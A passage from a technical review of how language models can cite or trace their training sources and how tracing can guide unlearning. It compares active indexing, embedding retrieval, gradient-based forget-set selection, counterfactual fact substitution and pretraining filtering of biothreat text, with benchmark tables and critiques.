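| Active, source to fact only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Active, fact to source only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Active, both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Recall was within 1.3 points of precision in every case. Repeating the title, which had worked on the artificial biographies, hardly helped here. Fact-to-source training helped more than source-to-fact training, probably because it closely matches the test task. Even the best version got about two-thirds or more of its citations wrong.

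The Wikipedia scores start high because the model had already learned many Wikipedia titles in pretraining, and the title is often the name of the entity in the question. GPT-4.1, prompted with three examples, scored 23.0% on Wikipedia and 0% on web pages and scientific papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because GPT-4.1 could not choose from the list of titles, and some of the web titles were written for the benchmark.

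### Knowing an identifier and using it

Huang and colleagues also trained models on the fictional documents alone and measured how often each model's first choice of title was right, given different amounts of information.

| Training | Whole document | Part of the document | Question and correct answer | Question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | 27.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
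| Passive indexing, more repetition | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 72.8% | 66.4% | 54.2% |

Repeating the same text taught the model which title belongs to which document but didn't help it cite a source for an answer. This suggests that training on more tokens doesn't fully explain why active indexing works better. A version that paraphrased the facts without adding questions that use the titles also did worse than active indexing.

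A model might guess a title from the topic of the question. Huang and colleagues tested this by ranking all 6,822 titles on similarity to each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title was easiest to guess and 40.0% when it was hardest, so guessing explains only part of the performance.

Adding more synthetic text kept improving the citations, even when it reached 16 times the size of the original documents. The text's quality also mattered. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, precision was 30.6% with synthetic text from GPT-4.1 mini and 25.3% with slightly more text from a much smaller model.

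Larger models also did better with active indexing. Precision on the fictional documents rose from 10.5% to 24.4% to 30.8% as the Qwen models grew from 3 to 7 to 14 billion weights, but it stayed at around 2% with passive indexing. The largest model tested is small by current standards, so the results don't show how far this trend continues.

Active indexing harmed ordinary language modelling less than the other methods did. After training on the fictional documents, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 26.5 with active indexing, 54.3 with passive indexing and 32.2 with no titles. Because perplexity rose even without titles, most of the damage seems to come from training on a narrow corpus. Mixing the documents into a full pretraining run might avoid much of it.

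Retrieving documents first is still more accurate when the search works well. On the fictional documents, a system with good search answered 62.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.9% for the model with active indexing. When 80% of the results came from a weaker search method, the retrieval system's accuracy fell to 19.8%.

### Matching an output to an index

A model doesn't have to memorise identifiers for a developer to build source-finding into it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe an alternative in Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with 8 billion weights. Its architecture expresses the internal representation of each token partly as a sum of concepts, about 33,000 of which have human-readable labels. To find related training text, the system works in four steps:

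1. Before any queries arrive, a separate embedding model turns each of about 11 billion training passages into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. When Steerling-8B produces an output, the system splits it into passages and averages the model's internal representation over the tokens in each one.
3. A small neural network converts this average into a vector that can be compared with those in the index.
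4. The system returns the training passages with the most similar vectors.

Compression reduces each passage's vector from 4,096 bytes to 64. The whole index takes 808 gigabytes, or about 73 bytes per passage, compared with around 240,000 for TrackStar's gradient index for C4. The system retrieves existing passages, so it can't return an invented source.

Madsen and colleagues say that they are measuring similarity, not causation. They describe the results as a scalable proxy for influence, but there is reason to doubt this because Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between embedding and gradient rankings when they compared attribution methods on fine-tuned models.

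The link to the model's own computation is also weaker than it might seem. Madsen and colleagues argue that similarity is meaningful if it reflects the model's representations, which is guaranteed when the same encoder is used for retrieval and prediction. Their index doesn't have this guarantee because its vectors come from a different model, so a passage would have the same vector whether or not Steerling-8B had trained on it.

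In a test of the index, searches for 1,000 of its own passages returned the right one in the top ten 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression loses little information. The test doesn't cover the network in step 3 or show whether the search results support the facts in an output. Embedding search can return pages on the right topic that lack the answer, as Li and colleagues found with their fabricated articles.

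### Does a correct citation name the cause?

A cited document can support an answer without having influenced it. This difference doesn't show up in Khalifa and colleagues' corpus because each fact appears in only one document, so a model that has learned the fact must have learned it from the document the test counts as correct. In an ordinary corpus, a model could learn Marie Curie's birthplace from a biography and cite a city guide that also mentions it.

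Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing closes this gap because it trains the model on each fact together with its source's identifier. They therefore treat a cited identifier as evidence that the model learned the fact from that source and that the source supports it. Their experiments test only whether the cited source is correct, and three features of the method make it doubtful that the identifier shows where the model learned the fact.

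The model produces the title after the answer. When Huang and colleagues supplied the correct answer, the model named the right title more often (66.4%) than when it had to use its own answer (54.2%), so it could identify the source of some answers it hadn't produced. The citation may come from a separate association between a claim and a title, which would work the same way wherever the answer came from.

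Second, the model may have learned the fact before it trained on any identifiers. Qwen-2.5 had probably seen many pages with the same facts as the Wikipedia articles in the benchmark. Third, active indexing restates the facts in synthetic questions and answers, which contain about seven times as many tokens as the documents. The model may have learned a fact mostly from this synthetic text, in which case deleting the cited document alone would change little.

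Citations can also be wrong. When asked when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023, the model gave the correct date from a fictional document but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen". That article can't have contained the answer, because the benchmark's copy of Wikipedia dates from 2019. In another case, a model gave a good explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada.

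Limiting a model to real titles prevents invented sources but not these errors. Without such a limit, models can invent sources very often. Huang and colleagues cite studies of chatbots from 2023 and 2024 that found up to 91% of references were invented, although newer models may do better.

In a check of a model trained on the fictional documents, 6.2% of the examples had a correct citation but a wrong answer. In another 7%, the cited document supported the answer but wasn't the one labeled correct in the test, so the published precision is somewhat too low.

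### An experiment to test causation

Testing whether citations are causal would require counterfactual retraining. Researchers could invent facts, state each one in two or three documents with different identifiers, and record which document the trained model cites. They would then retrain the model without the cited document and, separately, without an uncited document that states the same fact. Each removal would have to include any synthetic text written from the removed document.

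Let $p(S)$ be the probability of the correct answer after training on the documents in $S$, $D$ the full corpus, $c$ the cited document and $u$ the uncited one. The extra effect of removing the cited document is

$$[p(D)-p(D\setminus c)] - [p(D)-p(D\setminus u)] = p(D\setminus u)-p(D\setminus c)$$

If this difference is clearly above zero on average, the model tends to cite the documents that its answers depend on more. In the first example with the toy corpus, the probability of "Warsaw" was 0.78 without the biography and 0.77 without the city guide. If the model had cited the biography, the difference would be $0.77 - 0.78 = -0.01$, which is no evidence that the answer depended more on the biography.

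The documents should differ in how much the model learns from them, for example because one states the fact in many more ways. Otherwise both removals would have about the same effect, and the test couldn't distinguish a causal citation from an arbitrary one. The test would need several training runs per condition, as well as control runs that remove unrelated documents.

A useful control would be a model whose citations are known not to be causal. Researchers could teach it a fact from the biography, then train it to produce the city guide's identifier when given both the question and the answer. If the loss covers only the identifier, this stage never directly trains the model to say "Warsaw". A good causal test should show that the model's answer still depends on the biography, even though the model cites the city guide, which also supports the answer.

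Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues ran such an experiment, though both corpora are small enough to make it practical. The longest training run in *Cite Pretrain* took 320 GPU hours, and runs on fictional documents alone would need far less.

### Facts with many sources

Common facts create another problem for identifiers. If fifty documents state Curie's birthplace equally often, the model splits probability among their identifiers, as it does among conflicting answers, so each gets at most 2%. Suppose a model gives these identifiers 60% in total, or 1.2% each, and gives 5% to an irrelevant page with a popular title (the numbers are invented). The most likely single citation is then wrong, even though most of the probability is on correct ones.

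Merging duplicate pages under one identifier would help, and Huang and colleagues did this for near-duplicates in their corpus. Merging is harder on the open web, where Cheng and colleagues found that deduplication misses many copies of Wikipedia articles. Even after merging, independent pages that state the same fact would compete for the citation.

A model could cite several documents, but this can lower precision. On scientific papers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with active indexing had a citation recall of 32.8% and a precision of 13.2%, presumably because it listed several titles for many answers.

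### Could identifiers work for a web corpus?

The existing results suggest that citation gets harder as the corpus grows. Active indexing reached 46.7% precision on the fictional documents when the model trained only on them. In the main experiment, which used a corpus about 44 times larger, the 7-billion-weight model reached 24.4% on the same documents. The comparison is rough because the smaller experiment probably also used more synthetic text per document.

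C4 is about 400 times larger again, with roughly 160 billion tokens. Active indexing at the ratio used in the main experiment would add about 1.1 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Each passage would also need a distinct title, but many web pages share titles such as "Home". Numbers would be easier to assign than titles but harder for the model to learn. In a small test on scientific papers, a model given the full document picked the correct title 53.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% for numerical codes that grouped similar papers.

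Khalifa and colleagues suggest attaching identifiers only to sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would greatly reduce the cost and give readers better sources to check. But the model would learn many facts from pages without identifiers and then cite Wikipedia for them, so its citations would less often identify the documents that influenced it. That might not matter to a reader checking Curie's birthplace, but it would mislead a developer trying to find the pages that taught the model a false claim.

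## Can fact tracing guide unlearning?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain documents, or so that it stops giving certain information. Fact tracing could help to choose the documents:

1. Choose a fact, such as Marie Curie's birthplace.
2. Trace the documents that state it or that influenced the model's answer.
3. Put them in a forget set. The remaining documents form the retain set.
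4. Retrain the model on the retain set, or adjust its weights to imitate the result.

Retraining a large model for every request would take too much compute, so most methods adjust the weights.

### Erasing a document or erasing a fact

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) defines unlearning as removing both the influence of undesired data and the model's ability to generate the associated content. A method can achieve one of these goals without the other.

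In the first toy-corpus example, the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.80 after training on all five documents, 0.78 with the biography removed, and 0.15 with both the biography and the city guide removed. Retraining without the biography fully erases its contribution, but the model still answers "Warsaw". A developer could instead train the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about Curie. The model would then stop giving the fact, but its weights might still contain what it learned from the biography.

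A publisher who withdraws the biography wants its contribution removed, even if the model can still learn the same fact from the city guide. The forget set is then known in advance, so tracing is useful mainly for checking the result. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) takes this approach, testing whether a data owner's documents as a group still influence the model's responses. But someone whose home address appears in a model's answers wants the model to stop giving it, whichever page it came from, and that requires finding the pages first.

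The two goals also need different tests. If the publisher asks for the biography's removal, the model should assign "Warsaw" a probability of 0.78, not 0.01, because a model that had never trained on the biography would still know the fact. If the aim is to remove the fact, a probability of 0.78 means the unlearning failed.

### Predicting what a retrained model would say

A common way to unlearn documents is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, while ordinary training on the retain set protects the model's other abilities. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out that the developer doesn't know how far to raise the loss. In the Curie example, ascent should stop once the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78, but the developer would have to retrain the model to find the 0.78. Examples also reach the right loss at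 different times, so any stopping point is too late for some and too early for others.

Georgiev and colleagues' method predicts the targets. They train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the examples in its training set. For an input $x$, each training example $i$ gets a weight $\beta_i(x)$. If $f_x(\theta)$ is the current model's output and $F$ is the forget set, the predicted output after retraining is

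$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

They then fine-tune the model to match these predictions on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. The loss is the squared distance from the prediction, so going past the target increases it.

The experiments covered only image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. When the targets were the true outputs of retrained models, fine-tuning closely matched those models with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Predicted targets worked nearly as well, while earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

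The 5% excludes the compute needed to fit the formula, which they treat as a one-time requirement. Their tests of this step used between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models. Estimating the weights with TRAK instead took a thousandth of the compute, and the results were less accurate but still better than those of earlier methods. Extending the method to language models would be harder, because it needs a prediction for every possible output and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

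A linear formula also handles facts stated in several documents poorly. Suppose the random subsets include the biography and the city guide independently, each half the time. The biography raises the probability of "Warsaw" by 0.02 when the city guide is present and by 0.62 when it is absent, so its weight is the average, 0.32. The city guide's weight is 0.33.

| Removed | Predicted probability | Actual probability |
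|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| City guide | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The formula is right about removing both documents but badly wrong about removing one. With more copies, it can instead underestimate the effect of removal. If fifty documents state a fact and any ten are enough to teach it, nearly every random half of the corpus will contain at least ten of them. All the weights will be close to zero, and the formula will predict that removing all fifty changes nothing. Georgiev and colleagues found linear predictions accurate for images, but a fact repeated across a web corpus may be a much harder case.

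### Choosing the forget set by influence

Developers often know which answer they want to remove but not which training examples caused it. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) tests whether gradients can find these examples. Its method, RASLIK, compares a compressed gradient for the answer with one for each training example. The examples whose gradients point in the most similar direction form the forget set, and those whose gradients are closest to opposite form the retain set.

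In one test, they fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples about a virtual world mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions, then tried to make the models forget the virtual world. The table gives the word overlap between the models' answers and the reference answers after gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. A good method has a low score on questions about the virtual world ("forget") and a high score on other questions ("retain").

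| How the sets were chosen | OLMo 2 7B, forget | OLMo 2 7B, retain | Pythia 2.8B, forget | Pythia 2.8B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.174 | 0.264 | 0.440 | 0.506 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.193 | 0.282 | 0.421 | 0.485 |
| BM25 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.419 | 0.481 |
| RASLIK | 0.176 | 0.272 | 0.098 | 0.476 |
| From the true labels | 0.201 | 0.299 | 0.080 | 0.468 |

On Pythia, RASLIK did almost as well as the true labels, while BM25 was barely better than random selection. On OLMo, the selection method hardly mattered. A random forget set would contain only about one virtual-world example in eleven, yet it produced as much forgetting as any other. The unlearning procedure may have damaged OLMo so broadly that it gave poor answers regardless of what was in the forget set.

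Liu and colleagues' results are too mixed to support their conclusion that RASLIK consistently outperforms the alternatives, even the true labels. With a second unlearning procedure, random selection made Pythia forget more than RASLIK did (0.131 against 0.160), although it also retained less (0.221 against 0.247).

Small differences may also be noise. A second dataset taught the models to write science fiction in response to a greeting. On this dataset, the paper gives two different forget scores, 0.103 and 0.084, for the true labels on Pythia under the same unlearning procedure. Replacing half of that labelled forget set with unrelated examples only changed the forget score from 0.084 to 0.079 and the retain score from 0.147 to 0.149. If half the forget set can be irrelevant, we can learn little from this kind of test about how accurate tracing needs to be.

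The models learned both targets in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues chose models with public pretraining data so they could check that it contained neither target. A fact learned from scattered pages in pretraining could be much harder to trace and unlearn. Unlearning a forget set chosen by influence may also remove more than the fact, since retraining in Yu and colleagues' test harmed other facts with the same relations.

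### Using unlearning to trace

Unlearning can also serve as a tracing method. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) introduce UnTrac, which unlearns one training dataset at a time and measures how much the model's loss on a test set rises. A larger rise suggests that the dataset contributed more. A faster version, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set once and measures the rise in loss on each training dataset.

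The faster version, UnTrac-Inv, works because a small gradient ascent step on a document raises the loss on a query by about as much as a small ascent step on the query raises the loss on the document. Both changes depend on the same dot product of gradients. This symmetry breaks down as the steps add up, and UnTrac-Inv became less accurate when Isonuma and Titov ran it for too long.

Isonuma and Titov checked UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv against the results of retraining a model with 125 million weights without each of eight pretraining datasets in turn. For false answers to general questions, the correlation with the retraining results was 0.31 for UnTrac, 0.58 for UnTrac-Inv and 0.59 for TracIn. When the datasets differed in size, the correlations were 0.25, 0.36 and 0.08, respectively. Both versions of UnTrac clearly beat the older methods on toxic text, but Isonuma and Titov had used that test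 to choose their settings. UnTrac also ranks whole datasets, so it can't identify the page from which a model learned where Curie was born.

Berdoz and colleagues apply the reverse approach to individual passages. They make two copies of the model and take ten gradient steps on the sentence they want to trace, making it less likely in one copy and more likely in the other. They then rank training passages by how much the loss on each differs between the copies. In their tail-patch test on Wikipedia abstracts, training on the top three passages changed the sentence's probability by 101% on average, compared with 91% for BM25's top three. When they ranked passages using only the copy trained to make the sentence less likely, the average change was 83%.

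They also retrained a model from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. The loss on the traced text rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This is direct evidence of influence, but it covers only four passages generated by a small model trained on books to trace literary style. They did not run this test on the factual model.

The ranking also ignores the sign of the difference, so a forget set based on it could include passages that made the answer less likely, and removing those might strengthen the model's recall of the fact. Each trace requires two passes over the whole training corpus, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for the largest models.

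### The cost of teaching a substitute fact

Another way to stop a model from giving a fact is to train it on a false one, for example that Curie was born in Lyon. This doesn't imitate retraining, since a model trained without any text about Curie would have no particular tendency to answer "Lyon".

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with lowering the probability of the original text and with training the model to refuse. The models had to forget information about public figures. Ye and colleagues measured the "retain cost", the fall in accuracy on unrelated questions divided by the fall on questions the models were meant to forget. They also measured how often the models avoided made-up answers on HaluEval, a separate test. The ranges cover two or three methods of each kind.

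| Approach | Retain cost, Llama 3 8B | Retain cost, Mistral 7B | No made-up answer, Llama 3 8B | No made-up answer, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Lower the probability | 0.28–0.33 | 0.45–0.51 | 65.7–66.2% | 77.2–79.5% |
| Refuse | 0.44–0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 85.1–91.8% | 71.5–76.4% |
| Substitute a false fact | 0.61–1.30 | 0.71–1.60 | 38.2–45.4% | 33.5–70.6% |

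Substituting facts damaged unrelated knowledge the most. A retain cost above 1 means that a model loses more accuracy on other questions than on the ones it is supposed to forget. Substitution also made the models invent more answers on unrelated topics. Refusal training improved Llama's score on that test, but Ye and colleagues suspect this was only because the model refused more often.

The false facts can contradict one another, which is one cause of the damage. If a program generates each training passage separately, one passage may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as London. Nearly half the pairs of false passages had gradients pointing in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

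Ye and colleagues then wrote one consistent false profile for each person and generated all the passages from it. For Llama, accuracy on the questions to be forgotten fell from 48.8% with inconsistent passages to 37.6% with consistent ones, while accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 57%. Mixing in even 10% inconsistent passages removed the benefit. With the original model's scores as the baseline, the retain cost would fall from about 0.80 to 0.65, which is still more than twice that of plain gradient ascent.

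### Facts that come back

A fact may survive unlearning if the model can deduce it from what it retains. Suppose the forget set contains the biography and the city guide, which both name Warsaw, but not the quiz card, which says that Curie was born in what is now the capital of Poland. The model can still deduce "Warsaw" if it retains the fact that Warsaw is the capital. Unlearning has then failed if the goal was to remove the fact, but not if the goal was only to erase the two documents, because a model retrained without them could make the same deduction.

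Blocking a deduction requires removing at least one of its premises. If the corpus also says that Curie was born on Freta Street, and that Freta Street is in Warsaw, there are two deductions to block. Forgetting the two statements about Curie blocks both, while forgetting Poland's capital would block only one and make the model worse at geography.

Tests should also let the model write out its reasoning, because a fact missing from its immediate answer could reappear in a longer response.

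Further training can also bring a fact back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a topic. It suppressed knowledge of a sensitive area of biology well at first, but much of this protection disappeared when they fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text. That text was unrelated to the topic, so the knowledge had probably remained in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* also cites earlier studies in which a few hundred training steps or fewer undid existing safeguards. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that information can remain recoverable after influence-based unlearning too.

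The result is harder to interpret if the new training text states the fact, because the model might learn it again from that text. Researchers would need to compare the unlearned model with one that had never trained on the fact. If the unlearned model learned the fact in fewer steps, some trace of it had probably survived.

### Filtering a topic before training

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed the documents before pretraining because they wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. The stronger filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The weaker filter worked the same way in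 the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so to measure how much knowledge filtering removed, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test that scores each answer separately, without showing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models with circuit breaking. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

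The filtered models also stayed ignorant of the topic more reliably. Fine-tuning on general text didn't raise their scores, and they remained substantially resistant to learning the topic through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about it. They could still use the information when the prompt supplied it, which isn't factual recall. Adding false documents about the topic gave no clear further benefit and often raised the models' test scores.

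This is the strongest evidence here that removing text can prevent a model from learning something. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of the documents. They contrast such knowledge with toxic language, where filtering has been less successful.

But filtering out a topic is very different from removing one fact. A topic filter avoids many of the problems of tracing because it removes paraphrases, premises and background text along with statements of the fact. Removing 8% of a corpus to make a model forget one person's birthplace would be excessive. The filter might also miss many of the pages that mention a widely known fact such as Curie's birthplace, because those pages cover many topics.

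An average score at chance doesn't show that any particular fact is gone, either. The second test has 1,076 questions with four options each. A model that recalled 20 of the answers and chose the rest at random would score 26.4% on average, compared with 25% if it chose them all at random, and the difference is about the size of the random error. Researchers could test how narrowly filtering can work by removing the documents for a random half of the questions and comparing the model's accuracy on the two halves.
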